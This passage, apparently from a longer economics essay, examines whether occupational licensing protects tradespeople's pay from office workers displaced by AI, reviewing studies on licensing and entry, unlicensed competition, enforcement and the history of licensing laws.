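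A school-leaver who chooses plumbing because she no longer trusts a marketing degree adds as much to the supply of plumbers as a laid-off marketer who retrains as one. She is also more likely to appear in the apprenticeship figures, because she is under 25. But her choice is hard to attribute to AI, since high tuition fees or a friend's good wages could also have led to it.

The evidence that office workers are moving into teaching is somewhat better. Yoder reports that enrolment at Teach for America, which places graduates in schools, rose by 43 per cent from 2022 to 2025. Applications to Teachers of Tomorrow, another training programme, rose by 30 per cent in 2026, and its chief executive said that many entrants feared AI would eliminate their previous jobs. American public schools generally require teachers to have a licence, but these programmes offer graduates a quicker route into the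 classroom. An electrician's apprenticeship gives little or no credit for a degree in marketing, which may be one reason a displaced graduate would choose a licensed profession over a licensed trade.

### Why a licence deters people who have jobs

*Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity*, by Morris Kleiner and Ming Xu, is the main study of whether licences stop people from changing occupation. Kleiner and Xu used government household surveys in which the same people are interviewed more than once. They matched licensed workers with unlicensed workers who were similar in age, education and other characteristics and whose jobs needed similar skills. They then checked whether each person had been in a different occupation a year earlier.

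According to a 2020 research summary, licensed workers were 9.6 percentage points, or 24.1 per cent, less likely than unlicensed workers to have just entered their occupation. Pay grew by 5.4 percentage points more for people who switched into licensed work than for those who switched into unlicensed work, a difference worth about $1,834 a year to the average worker.

Licensing was a much lower barrier for people who had no job. In slides presented in January 2020, Kleiner and Xu estimated that it reduced entry by 13.3 percentage points for people coming from another job, but by only half a point for people who weren't employed. These estimates were preliminary, but the version published in 2025 also suggests a smaller effect on people without a job.

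Kleiner and Xu's explanation is that getting a licence costs an employed person more than an unemployed one. A clerk who earns $28 an hour and becomes an apprentice at $20.50 gives up $15,000 a year. If she has already lost her job and can't find another, she gives up only her unemployment benefits and the time she would have spent looking for work.

But not everyone without a job in these surveys was a displaced worker. A nursing graduate who starts work in a hospital also moves from outside employment into a licensed occupation, but has planned to do so for years. If the data include many such people, the licensing barrier could look low even if a laid-off clerk would find it high.

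The method also works poorly for the trades. A Texan who holds a journeyman's licence has spent about four years in electrical work, so he can't have entered the occupation last year. Licensed journeymen would therefore show a low rate of recent entry, even if the licence had deterred nobody. In states where apprentices need no licence, recent entrants would appear among the unlicensed.

The figures also imply that about 40 per cent of comparable unlicensed workers had changed occupation within a year, which seems too high. An earlier government estimate put the share among all employed people at 7.2 per cent. Surveys can record a change of occupation when someone describes the same job differently. This error is probably less common among people with clear job titles, such as nurses and electricians, so it could exaggerate the difference in how often licensed and unlicensed workers change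 occupation.

### Fees, schooling and minimum ages

*Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* (Jackson, 2023), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper, avoided some of these problems by using state law instead of workers' own answers to identify which occupations required a licence. Jackson followed 12,004 workers in 54 low- and middle-paid occupations between 2015 and 2022, and compared each person's occupation at two interviews 15 months apart. Where the state required no licence, about 9 per cent had just entered their occupation. A licensing requirement reduced this by 2.2 percentage points, or 24 per cent.

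If licensing cut entry by 24 per cent in the region with 1,000 electricians, 152 office workers would enter instead of 200. Once they had all qualified, the wage would be $26.04 rather than $25, so the licence would have prevented about a fifth of the pay cut. This is only an illustration, because Jackson's sample included no electricians or plumbers, though it did include glaziers, sheet metal contractors and heating and cooling contractors.

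Jackson then looked at which requirements kept people out. An extra $1,000 in fees, in 1999 dollars, reduced entry by 1.8 percentage points. Each extra year of required schooling reduced it by 0.2 points, and raising the minimum age by a year reduced it by 0.1 points. The number of exams had no detectable effect, as Friedman would have expected. The evidence for the other three effects is fairly weak, since each is statistically significant only by a loose standard.

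These requirements would hinder few displaced office workers. Where a state charges a fee, it averages $188, which Jackson estimates would reduce entry by only about a third of a percentage point. The typical requirements are a minimum age of 18 and a high-school education, and nearly every office worker already meets both. These rules may instead be a sign that a state is strict in other ways. Jackson suggests, for example, that a minimum age may stand in for experience. He didn't separately test the effect of required days of training and experience, which are the main hurdle for an electrician in Texas.

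Some of the licences in the study apply to people who run their own business, and for those licences Jackson counted only self-employed workers. In construction, high fees reduced entry by 7.7 percentage points. That result may reflect the cost of setting up as a contractor more than the cost of becoming an apprentice.

The study also did not follow displaced workers. Jackson left out people who were unemployed at either interview because there were too few, and his main sample contained no computer workers and hardly any clerks. When he included people from any occupation, the estimated effect was similar, at 1.9 percentage points, but less certain.

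Both studies find that licensing reduces entry, but they measure it differently. When Jackson used people's own answers about licences, as Kleiner and Xu had done, licensed workers in his sample were 1.4 percentage points more likely to have just entered their occupation. Kleiner and Xu's estimate fell to 1.5 points when they compared occupations that every state licenses with all others. An effect of about two points therefore seems more believable than one of nearly ten, at least for people changing jobs.

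### Where people leaving declining occupations go

*AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, by Song, Brand and colleagues, found that about 10.1 per cent of workers in declining occupations with high AI exposure changed occupation each year, the same share as in stable ones. The paper used household survey data from 2018 to 2024 and official ten-year projections to class these occupations as growing, stable or declining. If office workers were already leaving for the trades, the share changing occupation should have been higher in the declining group.

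People who left a declining occupation often entered another. Song and colleagues put the odds of this at 5.2 times the odds of reaching a growing one. That figure is relative to people leaving stable occupations and adjusts for the number of jobs in each occupation, so it makes moves to growing occupations sound rarer than they were. Of every 100 people who left a declining occupation for a different one, 38 entered another declining occupation. The paper's figures imply that about 28 entered a growing one and about 34 a stable one.

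Workers who left declining occupations were more likely to move into better-paid work if the new occupation was growing. Among white workers aged 35 to 56 with only a high-school education, 43 per cent of those who moved from a declining to a growing occupation entered one that typically paid at least 5 per cent more, compared with 30 per cent of those who moved to another declining occupation.

Song and colleagues didn't test whether licences kept people out of growing occupations. A billing clerk might become an order clerk rather than an electrician simply because she already knows most of the job. The survey data end in 2024, before much of the recent decline in young people's office employment. They suggest that a large early move from offices to the trades is unlikely, but they can't rule out one that began in 2025 or 2026.

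### Finding a place and living on an apprentice's pay

A shortage of training places may keep out more people than licensing does. *There's Still a Heavy Demand for Workers. It's in Blue-Collar Jobs* (Money Talks News, 2026) describes a report estimating that American employers will need 1.7 million skilled tradespeople a year until 2035, and that training may supply barely half of them. If so, a clerk who is willing to train might not find a place, even while employers are short of qualified staff. Supervision ratios make the shortage of places worse in some states, but contractors also have their own reasons to limit the number of beginners, who need teaching and may leave once they qualify.

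Rogelberg (2026), in *'A very leaky pipeline'*, attributes the expected shortage partly to an ageing workforce and partly to young workers who don't stay. Adding training places would help less if many apprentices left. Suppose a region takes on 100 apprentice electricians a year and 40 drop out. Keeping 20 of those 40 would add about as many electricians as creating 33 new places with the same dropout rate. Displaced office workers might be more likely to stay because they have fewer alternatives, but some would discover only on site that they disliked the work or couldn't physically do it.

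Some people who found an apprenticeship still couldn't afford to take it. A 45-year-old whose household depends on her old salary may have to refuse an apprentice's wage, even if a trade would leave her better off by age 60.

The legal minimum of about four years' training for a licence in a state like Texas may make little practical difference to someone who learns slowly or can't find a contractor to train him. Would-be carpenters also have to learn the work and find a contractor to train them, though few of them need a licence.

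### Data centres and vacancies

Any newcomers' effect on pay also depends on how much work there is. Entrepreneur, summarising a New York Times report, wrote in April 2026 that openings for plumbers, electricians, factory workers and similar jobs had fallen 40 per cent since 2022. It blamed tariffs, high interest rates that had frozen the housing market, and limits on immigration. Immigration limits would reduce the number of workers rather than the need for them, so they are an odd explanation for fewer openings unless a lack of workers also delayed projects.

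Official figures show a recovery over the following months. Construction firms had 305,000 openings at the end of June 2026, 81,000 (36 per cent) more than a year earlier, according to a builders' association's analysis of Bureau of Labor Statistics data reported in Seattle DJC's *Construction job openings jump* (2026). If construction openings were 40 per cent below their 2022 level in June 2025, this rise would have left them about 18 per cent below it. The comparison is rough, because the 40 per cent figure also covers factory jobs and the construction figure includes labourers and managers.

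The recovery has been uneven. The National Association of Home Builders' *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026) reports that openings fell again in August, but that data centre construction was up 46 per cent from a year earlier. Contractor's *Construction Industry Gains Jobs Amid Softening US Labor Market* (2026) likewise attributes the growth in construction employment mainly to non-residential projects.

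This pattern probably favours electricians over carpenters, because data centres need a lot of wiring while weak housebuilding reduces the demand for carpentry. Electricians would have done better than carpenters in such a market even if neither trade needed a licence, so if their pay now pulls ahead, that would not by itself show that their licences were the cause.

A boom can also hide the effect of an influx on wages. Suppose data centres raise spending on electricians' labour by 15 per cent in the region with 1,000 electricians. With no newcomers, the wage would rise from $30 to $34.50. With 150 fully trained newcomers, it would stay at $30, and incumbents might not notice that they had missed a raise. If the building work then ended and spending returned to its old level, the wage for all 1,150 electricians would fall to $26.09.

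A licence that kept the 150 workers out would hold the wage at $30 after the boom, but it couldn't prevent the fall from $34.50. A licence that only delayed them might do harm both during the boom and after it. If they began training at the start of a four-year boom, they would qualify just as the work ran out.

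## Competition from people without a licence

A displaced office worker doesn't have to wait four years for a licence if she can do some of the work without one. Electricians and plumbers already compete with homeowners, handymen and people who work illegally. This competition could grow quickly because none of them has to find a training place first.

### Five ways to work without a licence

The easiest option for someone with no training is to work on her own home. Connecticut allows this without a licence, even for wiring. Although the owner earns nothing, the electrician she would have hired loses work. People who have lost office jobs will probably do more of their own repairs, because they have more time and less money.

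Exemptions for small jobs let a newcomer with tools and enough skill charge for work without a licence. Marcketta explains in *Governor Signs Bill Increasing Minor Work Exemption for Unlicensed Contracting* that California's limit rose from $500 to $1,000 at the start of 2025, after a bill that originally sought $5,000. The local news site South Tahoe Now reports that the $1,000 has to cover labour, materials and all other costs. The unlicensed person may not hire helpers or take a job that needs a building permit, and her advertisements must state that she has no licence.

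Some tasks that border on a licensed trade need no licence, whatever the price of the job. Blair and Fisher (2022), in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, give the example of Colorado, where installing a water heater requires a licence but clearing a blocked drain doesn't. A newcomer could build a business on clearing drains alone, although she would have to learn the work first.

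A helper needs no training but does need an employer. In North Carolina, which licenses the firm, a helper can work under the contractor's licence. Running a firm is harder. California's law covers anyone who builds or repairs "by themselves or through others", according to the California Legislature's *Background Paper for The Contractors State License Board* (2024). A former office manager couldn't avoid the licence by selling building work and hiring other people to do it, but she might find a licence holder willing to lend his name. In the papers for its *Board Meeting* (2026), staff at California's Contractors State License Board describe a growing number of cases in which one qualified person covers several firms without properly supervising them.

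Illegal work is probably the hardest of the five for a complete beginner to start, at least in wiring and plumbing. She has nobody to teach her, the jobs are harder than the exempt ones, and she risks prosecution. It suits people who already know the trade, such as an apprentice who takes private jobs at weekends. Illegal work is much easier to start in simpler trades that some states license, such as painting.

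### Most household jobs are small

Many jobs sold online may be small enough to qualify for exemptions. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a large American website where customers describe a job and tradespeople bid for it. Across 58,129 fixed-price sales in fields where the state licensed at least some of the work, the median price was $125, and about nine in ten jobs cost $500 or less.

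At least nine in ten of these jobs would fall within California's present exemption on price alone, although some would need a permit. This figure is a share of jobs rather than of revenue, and a single rewiring can bring in more money than a dozen small repairs. The researchers also left out jobs with fixed bids above $3,500, and the site mainly serves households, so the data don't cover the large commercial projects that employ many electricians.

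### Whether customers look for a licence

The website displays a badge on a tradesperson's bids once it has verified his licence, typically about six days after he submits proof. Farronato and colleagues compared bids made shortly before and shortly after the badge appeared. The chance of winning a job didn't detectably change, although the comparison couldn't rule out an effect of about one percentage point. A tradesperson's chance rose by 2.8 percentage points after his first customer review, a large increase on a site where only 7 per cent of bids succeed. Even by the most favourable estimate, the badge helped a bid only as much as taking a few dollars off the price of a $200 job.

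The researchers also surveyed 5,219 people who had paid for work on their homes in the past year. Fewer than 1 per cent gave licensing as one of their top three reasons for choosing a tradesperson, while half mentioned price. About 37 per cent didn't know whether the law required a licence for the job.

These customers may have assumed that every bidder had the required licence. A bidder without a badge could also hold a licence that he hadn't submitted, so the study doesn't compare licensed people with unlicensed ones. But if customers pay little attention to licences, an unlicensed newcomer benefits whatever the reason. Her main disadvantage is a lack of reviews, and she could get some by doing a few jobs cheaply. In the published version of the paper, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) add some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

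Californians who complain to the state board seem to pay more attention to licences. In the board's 2025–26 survey of complainants, 46 per cent of those who answered the question said they had checked the contractor's licence with the board before hiring. Only 11 per cent of the people surveyed responded, and people who know the board well enough to complain to it are probably more likely than others to have checked.

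Licensing rules still affected prices on the website. Farronato and colleagues scored how strict each state's rules were for each occupation, based on fees, exams, experience and other requirements. They compared similar jobs under stricter and looser rules. An increase in strictness of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between Oregon's rules for pest controllers and Rhode Island's stricter rules for plumbers, was associated with 2.2 per cent fewer bids and 3.2 per cent higher prices.

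The price difference came mainly from large jobs. The estimated difference was about 21 per cent for jobs expected to cost more than $1,000, compared with an implied difference of only about 3 per cent for cheaper ones. The estimate for large jobs is imprecise, but the pattern fits the idea that unlicensed people compete mostly for small jobs.

### A website that checks licences first

Blair and Fisher studied 21 million customer requests on HomeAdvisor, a website that verifies state licences before it lets tradespeople join. The site sells each request to tradespeople as a sales lead, and the researchers recorded whether at least one tradesperson bought it.

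New Jersey provided a natural experiment when it began to license swimming pool contractors in 2019. The share of pool requests that contractors accepted fell by 10.2 percentage points, or 16 per cent, relative to other states. In a second comparison, between neighbouring counties on either side of a state border where only one state required a licence for the task, licensing reduced the share of requests accepted by 13.9 points, or 25 per cent. Customers made about as many requests as before, so the decline came from a shortage of tradespeople on the site.

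Fisher worked for Angi, which owns HomeAdvisor and would earn more from looser rules, but the two methods gave similar results. The study doesn't show how much work moved elsewhere. An unlicensed pool contractor whom HomeAdvisor turned away could still find customers through neighbours or a classified ad.

Evidence from the two websites suggests that licensing keeps unlicensed people out when someone other than the customer checks for a licence. If AI displaced many office workers, the policies of a few large websites could therefore affect tradespeople's pay almost as much as a change in the law.

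### Florida's roofers after the hurricanes

After Hurricane Frances in 2004, Florida issued an order that let general contractors do roofing themselves instead of hiring a roofing firm (Skarbek, 2008, *Occupational Licensing and Asymmetric Information*). Roofers from other states could get temporary licences if they submitted a sworn statement of competence from their home jurisdiction. The state issued a similar order after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

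Skarbek found little sign of harm. Construction revenue rose by 35.5 per cent from 2003 to 2005, so customers hadn't stopped buying for fear of bad work. Complaints doubled, and complaints the state thought might involve a real violation rose by 120 per cent between the financial years 2003–04 and 2005–06. But most of that increase came in the first year. In the second, such complaints rose by only 1.1 per cent, while revenue rose by 16.2 per cent.

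This is weak evidence about roofing, because both the revenue and the complaints cover the whole construction industry. Hurricanes destroy roofs, so construction would have boomed under almost any rules. Skarbek also had no figures on roofers' pay.

Even if the policy worked well, it is weak evidence about displaced office workers, because Florida admitted builders and experienced roofers, not beginners. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, the state again relaxed its rules only for people already in the building trades, with an emergency order that let general contractors do specialist work themselves, according to the trade magazine Building Enclosure. Unlicensed contracting during the emergency remained a felony. Louisiana, by contrast, kept its restrictions on roofers, plumbers and electricians after Katrina, and *Restricting Reconstruction*, a chapter on the two states, argues that this delayed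 Louisiana's recovery.

The Florida orders show how quickly a state can open a trade to people with related skills. Existing roofers had more work than they could handle, so they probably lost little to the newcomers. The same orders would have hurt them much more in a year of weak demand.

### How many contractors work illegally

The Contractors State License Board's *Enforcement and Public Affairs Committee Meeting* (2026) estimates that California has more than 70,000 unlicensed contractors, compared with 242,847 active licences. The estimate covers all kinds of construction, so it doesn't show how many of these contractors do electrical work or plumbing.

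One of the board's methods uses complaints. In 2024 it received 15,748 about licensed contractors and 4,646 about unlicensed ones. If both groups attract complaints at the same rate, the number of unlicensed contractors is:

242,847 × 4,646 / 15,748 = 71,645

There would be only about 36,000 unlicensed contractors if they attracted complaints twice as often, but there could be far more than 70,000 if their customers rarely complained, perhaps because they had knowingly paid cash to someone without a licence.

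The board also checked 111,109 construction businesses listed in a commercial directory of employers and found no licence for 70,840 of them. A similar check of business registrations in 36 cities, scaled up to the whole state, gave an estimate of 78,973 businesses without a matching licence. These methods probably count some licensed firms as unlicensed. The directory check matched only about 40,000 firms, a small fraction of the state's licence holders. Many licence holders may be missing from the directory because they have no employees, but a licensed firm would also fail to match if it traded under a name other than the one on its licence. The board wants more consistent business names to improve the matching. The checks may also miss people who work for cash, since they may not appear in any register.

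All three estimates are therefore rough, and their agreement may be partly a coincidence. A fourth check supports the broader point that unlicensed competition is common. The board identified 1,013 licensed contractors and 3,186 unlicensed ones in a month of classified advertisements on Craigslist in spring 2026. Some of the unlicensed contractors were probably offering small jobs that they may legally do without a licence.

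Enforcement reaches few of these people. CSLB reports that its fraud team ran 28 sting operations and spent 396 days on sweeps in 2025. Its investigations led to 869 legal actions, or about one for every 80 unlicensed contractors if there are 70,000. The board has the equivalent of 27 full-time staff to look for violations and 70 to handle about 1,400 complaints a month.

Sting operations can catch many people in one place, but they take a lot of work. Kleiner describes one in Hillsborough County, Florida, in which sheriff's deputies posed as homeowners and filmed workers at five houses. The deputies arrested 118 people for doing, or agreeing to do, jobs such as painting or installing recessed lights without a licence.

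Stricter enforcement wouldn't necessarily reduce competition either. The California board's staff propose writing to suspected unlicensed contractors to explain how to get a licence, and estimate that a 10 per cent response would bring 7,000 applications. Those who got a licence could compete legally for jobs of any size.

### Repairs with an AI's help

AI could make all five routes easier to use. Until now, diagnosing a fault has taken experience, which has protected tradespeople even where the law doesn't. A homeowner can describe or photograph a fault, and a chatbot can suggest the cause, list the parts and explain the repair step by step. A handyman could use the same help to take on exempt jobs that he would once have refused.

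No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how well untrained people do electrical or plumbing repairs with an AI's help, and no public usage figures seem to show how many such repairs people have finished. Companies promote AI assistants for home repair, but their marketing doesn't show whether the repairs worked or whether the customer would otherwise have called a plumber. A useful trial would give some people an AI and others an ordinary video, set them the same repair, and have a licensed tradesperson inspect the results.

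Free repair videos have been available for years, and people still hire plumbers. Unlike a video, an AI can respond to a particular boiler or fuse box, but it depends on what the user notices and reports, and it can't feel that a pipe joint is loose. It may also tell the user to stop and call an electrician, which would send some work back to licence holders.

Even a modest shift towards self-repair would lower pay. In the region with 1,000 electricians, suppose homeowners use AI to take over 5 per cent of the work by value. Spending on electricians would fall by 5 per cent and the wage would drop from $30 to $28.50, as it would if about 53 trained newcomers had joined the trade. A fixed limit on licences wouldn't prevent this, because the homeowners don't need a licence to do their own repairs.

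### Permits, inspections and insurance

Tradespeople can reply that a licence is only one of the things that keep amateurs away from dangerous work, and that the others remain even if an AI explains the wiring correctly. Larger electrical and gas jobs often need a permit, and an inspector may examine the result. In California, a job that needs a permit doesn't qualify for the small-job exemption, however low the price. A business that hires an unlicensed electrician may have trouble with its insurer after a fire, and the electrician could face a claim that he can't pay.

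Norway's experience supports this argument, because insurers and building inspectors there helped keep many immigrants out of plumbing and electrical work. Safety is also a good reason for outside checks. Farronato and colleagues warn that customers' ratings can miss dangers that appear only later, such as those from a roof repair that ignored basic precautions.

But these checks happen only if someone asks for them. A homeowner who pays a handyman cash to move a socket may never apply for a permit, so no inspector comes. California's Contractors State License Board found that many cities in the state issue business licences without asking for a contractor's licence number, or without verifying the number they are given. Customers can mistake the business licence for proof that the contractor is qualified.

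Unlicensed workers find it harder to get work on commercial sites. The main contractor has its own licence and insurance to protect, and when a project needs an inspector's approval before it can open, everyone involved has a reason to check that workers are licensed.

### Which tasks the law protects

The legal protection of a tradesperson's work varies by task as well as by trade. The details differ between states, but a typical division would be:

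| Protection | Typical tasks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Wiring a data centre or a new block of flats; installing gas pipes in a commercial building | The work needs a licence, and inspectors, insurers or the main contractor are likely to check |
| Weak | Adding a circuit or replacing a water heater in an occupied home | The work usually needs a licence, but the customer may not check and may not apply for a permit |
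| None | Small exempt jobs such as changing a tap; clearing drains in Colorado; repairs that owners may do themselves | Unlicensed people can legally do the work |

A plumber who mainly does small household repairs could lose income to handymen and homeowners soon after office layoffs began, even if no newcomer ever obtained a licence. An electrician working on a data centre would be safer at first. But licensed tradespeople can move between household and commercial work, and those who lost small repairs would start applying for jobs on commercial sites. Competition from unlicensed people would then lower pay even for work that requires a licence.

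## Whether competition leads incumbents to seek licences

Tradespeople who lose income to newcomers or unlicensed rivals can ask legislators for new or stricter rules. If legislators usually agree, tradespeople would have more protection during an influx of office workers than today's licences provide. Legislators have often granted such requests. According to Wright's *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War*, American governments before the war required a licence in the modern sense only from doctors, lawyers and ship pilots. States have since extended the requirement to hundreds of other occupations.

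### Protecting the public or protecting practitioners

One explanation is that licences protect people from risks they can't judge for themselves. A homeowner can't see whether the wiring behind a wall is safe, so a careless electrician can charge as much as a careful one. Bad work can also hurt people who didn't pay for it. The OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) gives the example of a poor audit, which may satisfy the company that bought it but harm the company's lenders and investors.

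The other explanation, which Stigler developed, is that practitioners seek licences to keep out competitors. The two lead to different expectations:

| | If licences protect the public | If licences protect practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Which occupations get them | Those whose mistakes are dangerous or hard to detect | Those with well-organised members |
| Where | Cities, where customers rarely know a practitioner's reputation | States where practitioners face many new competitors |
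| When | As work becomes more specialised | Soon after rivals arrive or practitioners form an association |

Much of the usual evidence fits both explanations. Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, point out that both predict fewer entrants, higher pay and a campaign by practitioners for the law. The explanations differ on whether licensing improves the quality of the work, which is hard to measure. They can also both be true. In a story that Law and Kim take from a 1952 report, a trade's spokesman tells a governor that its representatives are interested in both protecting the public and creating a monopoly.

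### A record of state laws since 1870

Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025, revised June 2026) provide the broadest evidence on this question in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*. Their database covers more than 250 occupations in 48 states from 1870 to 2020 and records when each state first licensed, certified or registered the people in an occupation. They call any of these steps regulation.

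New laws account for much of the growth in licensing. Carollo and colleagues estimate that if states had passed none after 1950, the share of workers in licensed occupations would have risen from about 6 per cent to 12 per cent, because the occupations already licensed grew. It actually reached 23 per cent. But states passed the most new laws in the early 1970s and have passed far fewer in recent years.

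The database leaves out city ordinances, which mostly concern construction. This matters for the trades because electricians seem to earn the largest premium in places with their own licensing rules.

### Why practitioners want more training than customers do

Carollo and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how a licensing law comes about. A politician cares about the public's welfare but also wants the support of organised groups, so those groups' interests count for more than other people's. A licence requires newcomers to train, which raises pay in two ways. Customers may value the work more, and fewer people enter the occupation. If licence fees are small, the effect on pay is:

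rise in pay = (ε × V + σ × C) / (ε + σ)

V is the percentage by which the training raises what customers are willing to pay, and C is the training's average cost as a percentage of pay. The elasticity ε measures how readily customers switch to other services, and σ measures how readily workers switch occupations.

Suppose ε is 1, σ is 3, the training costs 8 per cent of pay and customers value it at 4 per cent. Pay then rises by 7 per cent. A newcomer spends 8 per cent of pay to earn 7 per cent more, and the training costs society twice what it is worth to customers. But incumbents are usually exempt from the training and gain the full 7 per cent, so their association has good reason to campaign for the law.

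In this model, practitioners benefit most from a licence when the required training costs them little and costs newcomers a lot. They also benefit when customers value the training, so they have a selfish reason to seek licences where the public would benefit too.

A licensing system also has fixed costs, such as setting up a board. The model therefore predicts that an occupation with few practitioners in a state will usually remain unregulated.

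### Riskier occupations came first

To measure risk, Carollo and colleagues used software to score occupations from written descriptions of their tasks. One score reflects how serious a mistake would be and how often workers make decisions on their own. The others measure how complex the work is and how much contact it involves with other people.

States regulated riskier occupations more often and earlier. In 2020, an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on risk was about 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state. The effect was the same size for complexity and 9 points for personal contact. To study timing, the researchers compared occupations of a similar age that a state had not yet regulated. A one-standard-deviation increase in risk raised an occupation's chance of regulation by about 5 points, and the same increase in complexity raised it by 8.

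Risk doesn't explain every licence. Plumbers score only slightly above average on risk and well below average on complexity. Barbers score far below average on both, yet every state licenses them. Over the first half of the twentieth century, states extended regulation to increasingly safe and simple work.

The model predicts a link between risk and regulation even if politicians care nothing for the public, because practitioners gain from any rule that customers value. A plausible danger may also make a licence easier to defend. The link therefore does not by itself establish the public-interest explanation.

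### What early licences did for patients and plumbers

Law and Kim make the best case for the public-interest explanation. They studied 11 occupations, including plumbers, between 1880 and 1930, a period that includes the Progressive Era, when American governments greatly expanded regulation. People were moving to cities, where they could no longer rely on a practitioner's local reputation, and the work was becoming more specialised. States that were more urban licensed architects, lawyers, doctors and vets sooner.

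Law and Kim's evidence on medicine is more persuasive because it measures quality. States with stricter rules for doctors had fewer deaths from childbirth, from appendicitis and among infants, which competent doctors of the time could often prevent. Those states did not have fewer deaths from cancer or diabetes. Law and Kim also did not find that stricter licensing raised doctors' incomes, which counts against Friedman's view of the profession.

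The evidence that licensing served the public is weaker for plumbers. States where plumbers made up a larger share of the population licensed them sooner, but urbanisation had no clear effect. Law and Kim take the size of an occupation as a sign of its political influence, whereas Carollo and colleagues think a larger occupation can bear the fixed cost of regulation more easily. Carollo and colleagues also found that, before 1940, more urban states regulated slightly later than less urban states with similar numbers of practitioners, which weakens the argument from urbanisation.

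Law and Kim found that licensing had no detectable effect on the number of plumbers. Of the 11 occupations they studied, it clearly slowed entry only for architects, dentists, doctors and vets. Early laws may have been too weak to keep many people out. But Law and Kim relied on censuses taken ten years apart, so they could have missed a modest effect on plumbers.

### Predicting where immigrants would work

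The best test of whether competition leads to licensing comes from the large-scale European immigration of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Comparing states that had many immigrants with states that had few could mislead, because a boom in New York, for example, might both attract foreign barbers and give the existing barbers enough money to campaign for a licence.

Carollo and colleagues avoided this problem with a shift-share method, which predicts arrivals from earlier patterns instead of local conditions. For each occupation in each state, they multiplied three numbers for every country of origin: the number of immigrants who had reached the United States in the past five years, the share of earlier migrants from that country who lived in the state, and the share of its migrants in other states who worked in the occupation. They added the products across countries and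 divided the total by the number of native workers in that occupation and state.

Suppose 100,000 Italians arrive in five years, 30 per cent of earlier Italian migrants live in New York, and 2 per cent of Italians in other states are barbers. The method predicts 600 new Italian barbers in New York. If the state has 3,000 native barbers, that is 0.2 new Italian barbers per native barber. Higher demand for haircuts in New York would have little effect on the prediction, because the 2 per cent comes from other states.

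The method works because migrants from different countries tended to do different jobs. In 1900, most foreign-born barbers were Italian or German, and most foreign-born accountants were British. When Wisconsin began licensing accountants in 1913, it required them to be American citizens. Carollo and colleagues quote a historian who thought this requirement was important in protecting the new American profession from British competitors.

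### How much the arrivals mattered

Between 1870 and 1940, one extra predicted immigrant per native worker over five years raised the chance of regulation by about 11 percentage points and of a licensing law by 13. These figures come from comparing the same occupation across states in the same year, adjusting for each state's overall immigrant share. Counting arrivals over ten years instead gives much smaller effects, of 2 and 3 points.

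One extra immigrant for every native worker would have been an enormous influx. Suppose instead that a state doesn't license its 1,000 carpenters, and 200 immigrants are expected to join them every five years. Before 1940, the average chance that a state would license an unlicensed occupation was about 1.5 per cent a year, or 14 per cent over a decade. By the study's estimates, these arrivals would raise the ten-year chance to about 16 per cent.

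That may be too low, because immigrant numbers rose by only about a quarter of the predicted amount. If the 200 actually enter the trade, the ten-year chance would be nearer 23 per cent. Competition therefore seems to have made licensing more likely, but most carpenters in this position would still have had no licence ten years later.

Once a state had regulated an occupation, the number of immigrants in it rose by less than a tenth of the predicted amount, compared with about a quarter before. This doesn't necessarily contradict Law and Kim, who counted all practitioners. The total need not have fallen if natives took the places that immigrants would have filled.

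Displaced office workers differ from these immigrants in ways that would probably make the effect smaller. Many early licensing laws required citizenship or knowledge of English, which made licences especially hard for immigrants to get. Most office workers would easily meet such requirements, so incumbents would gain less from imposing them. Some of the support for those laws may have come from hostility to foreigners working in particular jobs. Office workers are also voters, and a politician who closed a trade to them might lose their support.

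The results also come from before 1940. From 1980 to 2020, states with more foreign-born residents were slightly less likely to introduce new regulation. That comparison doesn't isolate competition within an occupation, but it is a reason to doubt that legislators still respond to newcomers as they did a century ago.

### Founding an association

Practitioners who want their occupation licensed have to persuade a legislature, which is easier if they are organised. Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of 411 state associations for nine occupations, including accountants, dentists, nurses and estate agents. Within five years of an association's founding, its occupation was about 20 percentage points more likely to be regulated than the same occupation in a state without an association. The effect then levelled off. National associations had no such direct effect.

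Before they got an association, states had not been regulating the occupation faster than other states. But founding an association may have been part of the campaign for a law rather than a separate cause of it. In 1906 a member of Maryland's nursing association wrote that state registration had been the main early work of nearly all the state nursing associations. Twelve of the 21 had already secured it. Nurses who had decided to seek a law may have founded an association because they needed one to get it.

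Civil engineers are an exception. Their national society at first opposed licensing and fought bills in several states, and Carollo and colleagues found no link between founding an engineers' association and regulation. An association apparently makes licensing more likely only if its members want it.

None of the nine occupations is a building trade, so the 20-point figure may not apply to electricians or carpenters. The building trades also have more divided interests than nurses do. Unions and contractors often disagree about apprentice numbers, and legislators may hear from both.

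### Licences rarely disappear

A law that a trade wins during an influx of workers would probably outlast the influx. According to Carollo and colleagues, states have permanently repealed less than 5 per cent of the policies in the database. By contrast, states eventually replaced more than half of certification and registration laws with licensing.

*The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. In four of them, an attempt to bring the licence back soon followed. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983, considered a new law in 2000 and passed one in 2013. Germany also later restored some of the requirements it had dropped in 2004.

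Thornton and Timmons explain one reason why existing practitioners fight the repeal of a licence harder than they fought to get it. A new licence raises pay only gradually, whereas after a repeal newcomers can enter at once and pay may fall immediately.

Formal reviews have done little to change this. About 36 states passed laws requiring regular reviews of agencies such as licensing boards, but roughly half later repealed or suspended those laws. Hawaii's state auditor recommended at least three times that the state stop regulating barbers and beauty workers, and the legislature refused each time.

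Between 2011 and 2014, legislators in several states tried to repeal licences in groups, often to create jobs after the recession, and every attempt failed. A government that wanted to open the trades to displaced office workers would make much the same argument.

### Bookkeepers, accountants and the spreadsheet

Automation doesn't always lead a profession to seek protection. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and did calculations in seconds that had taken clerks hours. The OECD reports that the United States later had 400,000 fewer bookkeepers and accounting clerks than in 1980, but over 600,000 more accountants. These figures come from radio programmes broadcast in 2015 and 2019, so they don't include any later effects of AI on either group.

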